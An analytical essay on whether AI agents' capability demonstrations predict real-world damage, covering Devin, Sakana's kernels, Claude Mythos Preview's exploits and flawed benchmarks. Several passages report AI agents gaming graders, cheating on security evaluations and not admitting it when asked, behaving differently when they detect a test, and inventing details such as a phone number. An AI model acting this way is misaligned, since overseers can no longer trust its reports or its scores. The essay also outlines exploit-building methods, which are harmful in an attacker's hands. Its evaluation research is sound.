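# Do demonstrations of AI agents' capabilities predict real-world damage, or are they mainly marketing?

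## What a capability demonstration claims and what damage would require

An AI agent is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it) that uses tools such as a web browser or a command line to take many steps towards a goal without a person approving each one. A capability demonstration is any public showing that an agent can do something, such as a video, a case study, a test score or a flaw the agent found in someone's software. The companies that build agents regularly publish these demonstrations. Some present the agent as a capable worker. Others come with a warning that the agent could break into computer networks, and critics say such warnings are also advertising. The dispute is over what people can conclude from a demonstration about damage outside the laboratory.

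Lazzaro (2025), in *Some AI agent customers say reality doesn't match the hype*, found that some vendors use "agent" for systems that work on their own and others use it for software that follows a fixed workflow. The definition above uses the narrower sense.

### An agent at work

*Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, April 2026) describes in detail one agent's work on one task. The 17 researchers, from universities, government, civil society and industry, gave Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 a virtual Mac, an email account, a code-hosting account and an Apple developer account, and told it to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store.

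The agent wrote a small app for breathing exercises, drafted a privacy policy and put it on a public web page, filled in Apple's forms and submitted the app for review. This took 45 minutes and cost about $25. The agent then checked the app's status every five minutes until Apple approved it ten days later, bringing the total cost to about $1,000. It made two errors. It could not find the login details that the researchers had given it, so a person had to step in. It also gave Apple an invented phone number instead of asking for the real one, but the app passed review anyway.

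A language model by itself only produces text. A program called OpenClaw turned Claude's text into commands and mouse clicks. Software of this kind is called a scaffold, or sometimes a harness. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues describe a scaffold in *Did Google’s AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* (2026) as the layer of code, prompts and tooling that handles things like memory and access to tools.

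Scaffolds can change results a great deal. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules without instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by the benchmark's maker, ARC Prize, reports the model's scores under two scaffolds. Its best score was 62.7% with a minimal scaffold that treats every company's models alike, and 99.9% with one that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. A few months earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described a similar jump for an older model. A score therefore shows what a model can do with a particular scaffold, and an attacker may have a better one than the tester had. A low score may also result from an ambiguous task or a broken harness, as *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) points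 out.

### Five claims

Kapoor and colleagues warned, based on their experiment, that spammers might soon use agents to submit thousands of apps. They told Apple a month before they published. The warning is reasonable, but getting from one breathing app to a damaged App Store requires five separate claims, which people who argue about AI agents often conflate: the agent did the task once, it does it at a measured rate, it does it against defended targets, someone has used it to attack, and someone was harmed.

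The experiment shows that an agent published an app once. The app is on sale, and the group reported how much help the agent had: two dry runs, about eight hours of human set-up work, one intervention, and the approvals that Apple's rules reserve for a person. Without such an account, even this modest claim would be shaky, because readers couldn't tell the agent's work from its operators'.

The experiment gives almost no information about the success rate. After one success in one attempt, the standard 95% confidence interval runs from 2.5% to 100%. Narrowing it would require many runs under the same conditions. Each run costs $1,000 and takes ten days, so few groups will do them.

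Whether an agent could cause real damage depends partly on whether it can succeed against a defended target. Apple's review is a defence of a sort, and the app passed it with a false phone number attached. But the app was harmless and was submitted once, from a properly registered account. The group did not test whether a spammer's thousandth near-identical app would also pass. Similarly, an agent that breaks into a practice network has not been shown to be able to break into a bank whose security staff are watching.

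An investigator would have to find the spammers to show that someone has used agents to attack the App Store. Kapoor and colleagues note that the number of published apps has already risen, but an investigator can't tell from that number which apps come from spammers and which come from hobbyists who have started writing software with AI. The investigator might be able to tell them apart using account records and submission logs.

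Harm requires victims, such as customers who paid for junk. Spam that Apple rejects does little more than take up reviewers' time. Spam also existed long before agents, so an estimate of the harm agents add would have to subtract the harm spammers were already causing without them.

These claims don't build on one another, so evidence for one can't stand in for evidence for another. A criminal can do serious harm with an agent whose success rate no researcher ever measured, and researchers can measure a high success rate even if nobody has tried an attack.

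### Capability, propensity and damage potential

Researchers separate what a model can do from what it tends to do. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) defines a capability roughly as something the model would usually succeed at if it tried. A propensity is how often the model does something when it could. A model may know how to explain making a bioweapon and still decline to do so. The invented phone number is a small example of propensity, because the agent could have asked its operators for the right number but made one up.

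Capability and propensity need different tests. The App Store researchers told their agent that it was being evaluated. They argue that this did not weaken their result, because an agent that completes a task has shown the capability whether or not it recognised the test. That argument does not apply to tests of propensity. According to the press release for the 2026 International AI Safety Report, carried by AAP, some models can now distinguish evaluation from deployment and change their behaviour accordingly. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence of how a model will behave outside it.

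Propensities are also hard to score. In the usual statistical model of ability, the chance of success rises with ability and falls with the task's difficulty, so more ability is always better. With propensities, a system can fail by being too cautious as well as too reckless, so *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) proposes a model with both a lower and an upper limit for each task. According to *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026), the first work with this method covered four traits, none of which was a tendency to attack computers: a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion, and the habit of giving opinions beyond one's knowledge.

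Damage potential is the harm an agent could cause in the world, given who uses it, what it can reach and how its targets are defended. It depends more on the situation than on the model. The same agent could do little damage on a sealed test machine but a lot with an administrator's password at a hospital, so any formula for expected damage needs terms for users, access and defences as well as skill. It also needs a term for propensity, which is how often the agent refuses when a criminal gives the orders, or how often it does harmful things unasked when nobody has ordered any harm.

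Claims of usefulness and claims of danger also call for different evidence, even when they concern the same skill. Kapoor (2025), in *Building and evaluating AI Agents That Matter*, distinguishes capability, which he takes as success at least once in many attempts, from reliability, which is success nearly every time. His example is an assistant that orders food correctly 80% of the time: plainly capable, and hopeless as a product. Long tasks make the problem worse. If each step has an independent 1% chance of a fatal error, an agent finishes a 100-step task about 37% of the time and a 5,000-step task practically never. (Real agents catch some of their own mistakes, so the sum is too gloomy, but a buyer does have to worry about it.)

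An attacker may not need a reliable agent. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 50 independent attempts is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. This requires that attempts take little money or effort and that they are independent. If a defender notices the third attempt and fixes the vulnerability, later attempts no longer have a 5% chance. Still, an agent that is too unreliable to sell can do harm, so customer complaints are poor evidence that it is safe.

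### Why a company might exaggerate or understate

The most obvious reason to exaggerate is to make sales. Kapoor cites the fine that the US Federal Trade Commission imposed on DoNotPay, which claimed to automate a lawyer's work, for false statements about performance. Another reason is to attract investment, because funders treat test scores as signs of a company's worth. Kapoor contrasts the funding and valuations that followed strong coding scores with a month-long trial in which the firm Answer.AI gave Devin, a coding agent made by Cognition, 20 practical tasks and saw it complete three. That result is old and is weak evidence about current agents, but the incentive remains. A third reason is prestige. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reported that OpenAI proclaimed the era of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the breadth of human ability,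 on the basis of the 99.9% score above.

Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that warnings of extinction also promote AI as extraordinarily powerful.

Vendors also have reasons to play down dangerous capabilities. In the survey of more than 40 customers that Lazzaro reported, security was among the chief concerns about agents, along with reliability. A vendor that describes its agent as good at hacking gives those customers a reason to hesitate, regulators a reason to act, and a victim's lawyers a document to quote in court. These motives can also affect testing. When OpenAI's model scored badly at puzzles, the company looked for the fault in the scaffold and fixed it. A company whose model does badly at hacking has less commercial reason to look for a better scaffold, so an honest test can still understate the danger.

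Suppose a company's motive to advertise is so strong that it would announce that its agent can break into networks whether or not this were true. The announcement is then equally likely in both cases, so a reader who hears it should be exactly as confident in the claim as before. Becoming more doubtful would also be a mistake, because the motive makes the announcement uninformative, not evidence against the claim.

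Independent checking settles such cases, and it has refuted some claims and confirmed others. Kapoor describes an agent that supposedly made code for graphics chips up to 150 times faster. A closer look showed that this implied a speed 30 times beyond the chip's theoretical maximum, because the agent had gamed the measurement. OpenAI had every reason to promote its 99.9% figure, but ARC Prize obtained that score in its own testing. ARC Prize also reported the lower score from the standard scaffold and said that it was not calling the model a general intelligence.

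Many announcements fall between these two. In May 2026 Google said that its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Rabanser and colleagues pointed out that the prompt was many thousands of lines long, and that Google had not released the prompt, code or logs. They called the announcement "effectively a press release". They still thought such demonstrations shouldn't be dismissed as puffery, because this one added to the evidence that agents can work for very long periods without getting stuck.

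### Three positions

Some writers see claims of AI danger as mainly promotion. Richard Seymour argues in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that insiders who warn of catastrophe are telling investors that their own work is supremely important, and that this fantasy distracts from damage AI is already doing. In *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, Marx (2026) makes the same charge about stories of "rogue" agents that "escape". In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, published on a campaign group's website, Jones (2026) uses the word "criti-hype" for exaggerated self-criticism that advertises a technology's power, and complains that journalists repeat round-number odds of extinction without asking what supports them. Bender (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence* that the field's name was a marketing term from its first use in a 1950s grant proposal.

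Much of this criticism is aimed at predictions of human extinction, which no present test can confirm. The claim that an agent broke into a particular network is different, because outsiders can try to repeat the break-in. The suspicion about motives still applies to such claims, but critics who say there is no evidence have to argue that separately for each one.

Others regard the warnings as broadly accurate. The International AI Safety Report, which more than 30 nations and international organisations support, is hard to explain as marketing. According to ASIS International, it states that general-purpose AI is "already causing real-world harm" and that further advances may bring risks "that have not yet materialized". According to its press release, an AI agent placed in the top 5% of teams in a major cybersecurity competition in 2025, and underground markets sell ready-made AI tools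 that lower the skill an attack requires. The competition result is evidence of capability under contest rules, and the markets are evidence that criminals want the tools, but neither shows how many people have been harmed. The report's statement about existing harm covers every use of general-purpose AI, from faked images to hacking.

A third view is that the capabilities are real but will take time to affect society. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal, but gradually. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that society will feel the effects only as fast as people and organisations change. They reject the view that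 superintelligence will overcome every obstacle, which they attribute to many AI chief executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics. They also object to treating existing institutions as fixed.

Kapoor and Narayanan do not offer their view that AI will be adopted slowly as reassurance about attacks. In May 2026, in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, they replied to the writer Derek Thompson, who accepts their account of slow effects on jobs but thinks the risks are abnormal enough to justify extraordinary government action. They said their case about misuse rests on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a given capability, and on how much societies invest in resilience. It never rested on slow adoption, since an attacker does not have to wait for an organisation to change its habits. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with an easily checked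 result and on open-ended ones. Much of hacking seems to belong with the checkable tasks, because a break-in either works or it doesn't. If so, their own reasoning would predict fast progress in hacking.

People who dismiss claims of danger as marketing and people who think them accurate disagree most sharply about whether outsiders can reproduce the capabilities companies announce, and whether those capabilities still work against real defences. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan largely accept that the capabilities are real. They disagree with the more alarmed camp about how much harm the capabilities will cause once defenders have the same tools, and only records of attacks and losses can settle that.

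## Company announcements and staged demonstrations

Outsiders usually can't tell how much of an announcement is true until they can use the product or examine what it produced. In two early cases, they found much less than the company had announced. In one, the company had shown only selected successes, and in the other, its test was faulty.

### Devin

In March 2024 the start-up Cognition introduced Devin, which it called the first AI software engineer. Wu (2024) wrote in *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* that Devin had built and published a website, fixed bugs in a programmer's open-source book, and done paid jobs from Upwork, a freelance marketplace. Wu did not say how many jobs Devin had tried.

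According to TweakTown's *World's 'first AI software engineer' fails 85% of its assigned tasks*, the developer Carl Brown reviewed Cognition's Upwork video within weeks and found that Devin had not done the job the customer advertised, and that it had made errors in its own code and then fixed them. The customer later published a video supporting Brown.

Cognition put Devin on general sale that December for $500 a month, and users began recording its results. *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (Husain, Flath and Whitaker, 2025) lists all 20 tasks in the Answer.AI trial mentioned earlier, of which 14 failed and three were inconclusive. Devin copied data from one office program to another in an hour, with a few minutes of human attention. When the team asked for something their hosting service does not support, Devin tried for more than a day and invented features that did not exist. In a security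 review, it found some real vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could use) and made up others. The team could not predict which tasks would work. In *Testing Devin*, tuliren (2024), an engineer at Liquid AI, reported spending $212 on ten tasks, with one complete success and one partial success.

Cognition's own figures had suggested that Devin would fail most of the time. Wu's post reported that Devin scored 13.86% on SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports from open-source projects, compared with 1.96% for the best earlier system. That is a failure rate of about six in seven. Answer.AI's success rate was 15%. The close match is partly luck, because the tasks were different and Answer.AI tried only 20, but anyone who looked at the score instead of the videos would have had roughly the right expectations.

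Devin could be worth paying for despite its high failure rate. In *Thoughts on Devin after four months*, tuliren (2025) still listed routine tasks that Devin got wrong, but had taken out a personal subscription and thought it a good investment.

### Sakana AI's faster GPU code

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that uses language models to rewrite kernels, the small programs that do AI's arithmetic on graphics chips (GPUs). The company claimed speed-ups of 10 to 100 times over the versions in PyTorch, a standard AI toolkit (Clark 2025, *Import AI 401*). Clark also notes that a Twitter user examined the kernels and found that some were bogus.

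Sakana then admitted that its system had found a flaw in how the test program handled memory, which in some cases let the system avoid the check for correct answers. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) includes the company's statement. Kapoor's comparison with the chip's theoretical maximum, described earlier, revealed the same problem using only arithmetic.

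Stanford Scaling Intelligence's *KernelBench v0.1* describes how a kernel can pass such a test without doing any work. The test program reads the answer from a region of memory. If that region still holds the right answer from an earlier calculation, a kernel that computes nothing looks correct and extremely fast. One defence is to keep a second set of tasks that the agent never sees, and *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* uses this method to measure the problem.

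Sakana's failure was different from that of Cognition's video, because Sakana seems to have published its precise figure in good faith, even though it was wrong by a factor of a hundred.

### The announcement of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) claimed that the model had found thousands of zero-days (vulnerabilities unknown to the software's makers), including some in every major operating system and every major web browser. It also claimed that the model had found nearly all of them, and developed many exploits (working methods of using a vulnerability), without human steering. The company wrote that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

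Anthropic called the restricted release Project Glasswing. It gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could look for flaws in their own systems. Anthropic also offered them up to $100 million in usage credits, donated $4 million to open-source groups, and promised a public report within 90 days.

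*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's technical account from the same day, describes how its staff ran the searches. They put a program and its source code on a machine cut off from the internet and gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability. Many copies of the model worked at once, each starting from a different file. Another copy then read each bug report and judged whether the bug was real and worth attention.

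Readers could check very little of this at launch. Software makers had fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws, and publishing the others would have revealed them to attackers. The strongest evidence was the few repaired flaws, which anyone with the skill can inspect. These included a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that let an attacker crash machines remotely, and a 17-year-old one in FreeBSD that let anyone on the internet take complete control of a file server.

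Carlini and colleagues published hashes for some of the unrepaired flaws. A hash is a short string computed from a document. It does not reveal the document, and nobody can feasibly make a different document with the same hash. The company can therefore prove it had the document in April by publishing it later. Until then the hashes prove very little, and Carlini and colleagues point out that the files behind them could be empty.

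The claim about thousands of serious flaws is partly an extrapolation. Security contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports by hand. They agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. Carlini and colleagues calculated that, if the rest were similar, the model had found over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more of high severity. A random sample of 198 would be large enough, with a margin of error of about four percentage points on the 89%, though critics mocked the small number of reviews. But the sample was probably not random, because Anthropic sends its most severe findings to reviewers first, and the model's ratings may be less accurate for less severe findings.

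A company that withholds a product gives up sales, which makes its warning more credible than one about a product already on sale. Willison (2026), an independent developer, accepted Anthropic's reasoning in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. But Anthropic gave up less than it seems, because partners were to pay once their credits ran out, and withholding the model also stopped sceptics from trying it. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, recalls that OpenAI at first held back GPT-2, an early text generator that turned out to be harmless, though he thinks the danger this time was specific and real.

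Anthropic has since widened access. It added about 150 organisations in June (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026), and in October it opened its strongest models, with fewer blocks on security work, to security professionals who qualify.

### The Firefox 147 test

The most quoted number from the launch is 181 working exploits for the browser Firefox. Critics correctly objected that the test used neither the complete browser nor flaws that Mythos Preview had found. Anthropic stated both facts in the model's system card, the document in which a company reports a model's test results.

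An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found crashes in Firefox 147, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had fixed the underlying flaws in version 148. Anthropic sorted the crashes into 50 categories and gave them to Mythos Preview. The model worked on SpiderMonkey, the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript, inside a program that imitated the Firefox process that displays web pages. Anthropic left out the browser's sandbox, which keeps a hijacked page away from the rest of the computer, and other protective layers.

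The model had to copy a secret file to another directory. JavaScript cannot do this by itself, so success meant making the engine run code the model had chosen. The model got five attempts from each category, 250 in all. Full success scored 1, and a controlled crash, a step towards full success, scored 0.5. The model succeeded fully 181 times and partly 29 times.

Almost every full success used the same two flaws, whichever crash the model had started from. Anthropic therefore ran the test again without them. hugobowne transcribed the values from the system card's charts in two sets of notes, *Section 3* and *Firefox 147*:

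| Model | Full success, all flaws | Full or partial success, all flaws | Full or partial success, two flaws removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 0% | 4.4% | 12.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.8% | 15.2% | 7.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 72.4% | 84.0% | 85.2% |

Without the two flaws, Mythos Preview's rate of full success fell from 72.4% to 4.4%, or about 11 attempts in 250.

So 181 is the number of successful attempts, not the number of different flaws. Across both versions of the test, the model turned four distinct flaws into code execution, while Opus 4.6 did so with one. These results are weak evidence for any general success rate, because a set of crashes with one more or one fewer easy flaw could have changed the figure by tens of percentage points. It is also unclear how good 4.4% is, since some of the remaining flaws may be impossible to exploit and Anthropic did not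 give the same set to human experts.

The test is still good evidence that Mythos Preview can pick out the most useful crashes from a set and build working exploits from them. It did so repeatedly, while Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. The result would also be much harder to fake than Sakana's speed-ups, because copying the file required real control over the engine.

An attacker who wanted to take over a Firefox user's computer would also need a flaw that Mozilla had not fixed or whose fix the user had not installed, a second exploit to escape the sandbox, and a way to bring the user to the page. Carlini and colleagues claim that the model once chained four flaws into an exploit that escaped a browser's sandboxes. That claim matters far more for predicting damage than the Firefox test, but the flaws were still unfixed and no outsider could check the claim in April.

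### The critics' case and the replies

flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, written on a security blog six days after the launch, makes the fullest case against the announcement. It argues that Anthropic's three documents support one another in a circle, that the headline number of flaws does not appear in the system card, and that no partner had confirmed a specific finding. The $100 million, it adds, consisted of free use of the product that the partners were supposed to assess. It also quotes failures from the system card: outside testers found that an early version could take over small, poorly defended networks, but it found no new way out of a properly configured and updated sandbox.

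Much of this was fair in April, but flyingpenguin's conclusion about the Firefox test depends on a mistaken comparison. It compares Mythos Preview's 4.4% with Sonnet 4.6's scores and concludes that the two models cannot be told apart. The 4.4% counts only full successes, while Sonnet's 12.0% includes partial ones. With partial successes included, Mythos Preview scored 85.2%.

The complaint about partners became outdated when Mozilla published *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, which lists individual flaws the model found, including ways to escape the sandbox, which the April test had omitted. Mozilla adds that an attacker would have to combine these with another exploit to take over the whole browser.

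The critics' best evidence came from AISLE, an AI security start-up that tested small, freely available models on flaws Anthropic had showcased. All eight models detected the FreeBSD flaw, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens (a token is a short piece of text). On the critics' argument, withholding an expensive model protects nobody if cheap ones can do this. But AISLE already knew which flaws to show the models, and recognising a flaw that someone has pointed out is much easier than finding it among thousands of files. Detecting a flaw is also a different task from building an exploit for it.

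*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by the independent research group Epoch AI, concludes that Mythos Preview's capabilities "aren't just 'hype'". Based on about fifteen benchmarks, Epoch AI judges that the model was clearly a large advance in building exploits, but it is much less sure about finding flaws. Glasswing's partners found many flaws, but they also suddenly had a great deal of money to spend on looking, and older models might have found the same ones on the same budget.

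Epoch AI also addresses an objection based on GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model that matched Mythos Preview on several security tests and caused no catastrophe when it was released. Some of those comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, and others used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

A later test, ExploitBench, addresses the complaint about the two flaws more directly. It contains 41 flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome, and leaves the standard protections switched on. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits*, Mythos Preview, with occasional hints from people, could run any code by exploiting 21 of the flaws, and GPT-5.5 could by exploiting two. Mythos Preview's average score barely dropped without hints. Anthropic ran its own models, and the benchmark's developers then verified the results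 from the transcripts.

Anthropic later reported that the model built working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches, but noted that an attacker must also find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. The critics were therefore right that the Firefox test was a poor guide to real attacks, but wrong to infer that the model was no better than its predecessors.

### What a demonstration can leave out

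Companies choose which successes to show, which does little harm if they also report how many attempts they chose from. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers. The model picked 40 as promising, more than half of its attempts to exploit these worked, and the staff wrote up the two they thought most impressive. Readers can estimate a success rate from these figures. Wu's list of Devin's achievements didn't include the number of attempts, except for SWE-bench.

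Human help is harder to see. Carlini and colleagues describe a web page that could take control of the computer of anyone who visited it. The model found the flaws and built the first part of the attack without help, but staff then worked with it to make the attack that severe. Readers who remember only the words "fully autonomously" will credit the model with the whole attack. Anthropic's own employees made a similar mistake. The system card describes several early internal claims that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution by itself. When Anthropic followed up, it found that each contribution was real but smaller than people had first thought, or different. In some cases the model had carried out an approach that a person had specified.

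The FreeBSD attack worked on a real product, but the target was easy. FreeBSD normally has a protection against this type of flaw, but it did not cover this code because of how the programmers had declared one variable. FreeBSD also loads its core at a predictable place in memory, which spared the attacker another step. Linux was much harder. Mythos Preview found many Linux flaws that an attacker could trigger from another machine, but after several thousand scans it had not turned any of them into a working remote attack. All its successful Linux exploits required the attacker to already have an account on the machine. Anthropic published the failure to attack Linux remotely, which is more useful for estimating damage than another success would have been.

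The costs that companies publish can be misleading. The run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues explain that nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed, and that the whole search took a thousand runs and cost just under $20,000. The search also produced several dozen other findings, so the average was probably a few hundred dollars per finding, before paying anyone to check them. A criminal gang could easily afford that. The comparable figure for Devin was $212 for one finished task.

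### Forecasts against outcomes

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic. Advances they expected in six months tended to arrive in six to 18 months. This suggests that company announcements were not mostly hype. Nearly everyone else had expected too little progress, and superforecasters, the people with the best record of predicting geopolitical events, were among the least accurate. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to take until around 2054 to solve a mathematics problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

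AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) scores the companies lower, with one hit among five settled predictions. The misses include predictions by OpenAI chief Sam Altman that agents would join the workforce in 2025 and by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that AI would write 90% of code by then. But the site deliberately collects the loudest predictions, and five is a very small sample. It also counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss, whereas Todd would call it slightly optimistic. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario of very fast progress and found that actual progress was about 65% as fast, an estimate they later raised to about 75%.

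Given these records, it is unreasonable to dismiss a claim about capability just because a company made it. The records offer much less support for claims about consequences. Todd's clearest examples are test scores and revenue. He notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now. None of the three records includes a scored prediction of damage from cyberattacks.

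### When a claim is false

Sakana publicly corrected its claim within days, after outsiders found flaws in its results. Regulators can also punish a company that misleads its customers, as with the DoNotPay fine that Kapoor cites, and they can test a service that is on sale.

A false claim that a model is dangerous would be harder to punish. The public cannot buy the model, so few customers could complain of a loss, and the proof may stay secret for months for good reasons. Investors might have a case if they had relied on the claim. For Mythos Preview, the more practical check is Anthropic's promise to publish the documents behind its hashes within 135 days of reporting each flaw to the software's makers. Anyone can then compare the documents with the claims, although there is no deadline for flaws that Anthropic has not yet reported.

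## Benchmark scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. The tester counts failures as well as successes, and other people can run other agents on the same tasks, so a benchmark avoids the main weakness of Cognition's video. Benchmark scores can still be badly wrong, and even a correct score may come from conditions that no attacker would face.

### How a benchmark produces a score

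SWE-bench, on which Devin scored 13.86%, is a typical example. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how it works. Each task is a bug that programmers reported and fixed in one of 12 open-source projects. The agent receives the bug report and the code from before the fix, and writes its own change. A program called the grader runs tests that the agent has not seen. Some check that the bug is gone, and others that the change has broken nothing else. The agent solves the task if every test passes, and its score is the share of tasks it solves.

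Many security benchmarks use capture-the-flag tasks. The agent has to break into a prepared system and read a hidden string, the flag, so the grader only has to compare two strings.

The tester also chooses a scaffold and a budget of time, money or steps. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks, none of them about security. On a web-browsing benchmark, two combinations of model and scaffold scored within two percentage points of each other, but one cost $171 to run and the other $1,577. Letting a model reason for longer did not raise its score in 21 of 36 comparisons. The researchers also point out that an agent gets the same zero whether it declines a task or leaks the user's credit card details while failing it, a difference that matters for estimating damage.

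### One attempt or sixteen

Testers often report pass@1, the share of tasks an agent solves in a single attempt. Others report pass@k, the share it solves at least once in k attempts, which can be much higher. An agent with a 10% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt has a 27% chance of at least one success in three attempts, 57% in eight and 81% in 16 (1 − 0.9¹⁶).

Developers have reported security results at several values of k, the number of attempts per task. Epoch AI lists them in an appendix to its review of Mythos Preview. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses pass@1 for its capture-the-flag tasks. OpenAI has used pass@12 for its capture-the-flag tasks and pass@16 for its simulated networks, but pass@1 for CVE-Bench, a set of attacks on web applications. Anthropic used pass@8 for 405 smart contracts, which are programs that hold cryptocurrency. A gap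 between two scores with different values of k may reflect the number of attempts more than the models' abilities.

Readers can't convert between pass@1 and pass@16 scores without the results for each task. An agent with a pass@1 of 10% across a benchmark will have a pass@16 of about 81% if it has a 10% chance of solving each task on every attempt, but only 10% if it always solves one task in ten and never solves the rest.

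Extra attempts also give the grader more chances to make a mistake, as Kapoor warned. If a grader accepts 2% of wrong answers, an agent that cannot do a task has a 28% chance of passing it at least once in 16 attempts.

### Wrong answers that pass

In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) set two conditions for a sound benchmark. An agent should be able to solve a task if and only if it has the skill being tested, and the grader should pass an answer if and only if it is correct. They checked ten popular benchmarks and found that seven had faulty tasks and seven had faulty grading.

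τ-bench, one of the ten benchmarks, imitates customer service at an airline. In 38% of the airline tasks, the customer asks for something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse. The grader checks that the booking records haven't changed. An agent that does nothing therefore scores 38%, slightly more than an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

Zhu and colleagues also found errors in CVE-Bench, which is named after CVEs, the entries in a public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. In one kind of attack, the attacker sends a database the command SLEEP, which makes it pause, and works out secret data from how long the reply takes. The grader only checked whether the database's log contained the word SLEEP, so an agent could pass by writing it anywhere, even where the database would never run it. This error raised measured success by 32.5 percentage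 points. Another error let agents contact a forbidden server directly instead of making the hacked application do it, as the task required. Fixing that lowered measured success by a further 10 points. *CVE-Bench v2.0* describes the fixes for both errors.

It is harder to establish how often agents actually benefit from such errors, but *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how much they could. The group, at the University of California, Berkeley, built BenchJack, a tool that searches a benchmark for ways to score without doing the work. It found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks and got near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving a single task. For SWE-bench it needed only a nine-line file, which the testing software loads automatically and which changes every test result to a pass.

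BenchJack was used to find ways to cheat, so its results don't estimate how inflated published scores are. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has better evidence because it searched the logs of its own past tests. Hamin and Edelman report in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* that agents succeeded by cheating in at least 0.3% of runs on Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks, and at least 4.8% of runs on CAISI's private version of CVE-Bench. In one CVE-Bench run, an agent was supposed to make a server hang by exploiting a particular flaw, but it flooded the server with random data instead. That might satisfy a real attacker, but it does not show that the agent could exploit the flaw. Unsuccessful attempts to cheat were much more common than successful ones.

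CAISI's logs cover models from 2025 and earlier, and newer models may be harder to test. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model it had examined sometimes tried to cheat in security tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* put the rate for GPT-5.4 at 14.1%. AISI reads transcripts by hand before it publishes a score, and believes that no undetected cheating has inflated its results. But it says that cheating significantly affected an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an independent evaluator. Asking the models does not solve the problem, because they often did not report cheating when asked.

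*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) cites work by Cao, Driouich and Thomas in which 27% to 78% of agents' reported successes reached the right result but violated the required procedure. An employer would count many of those as failures, but someone using an agent to commit a crime probably would not.

### Leaked solutions and faulty tasks

Agents can also score well by finding the answers. IQuest-Coder-V1 had a claimed score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, but Wang and colleagues report that it found about a quarter of its correct answers in the project's history, which still contained the programmers' fix. In CAISI's tests, GPT-5 downloaded a write-up of an old hacking competition and submitted the flag printed in it. According to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), the developer found that all four agent benchmarks it used were open to such leaks. It removed the history from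 the affected tasks before scoring its models and offered the repairs to the benchmarks' maintainers.

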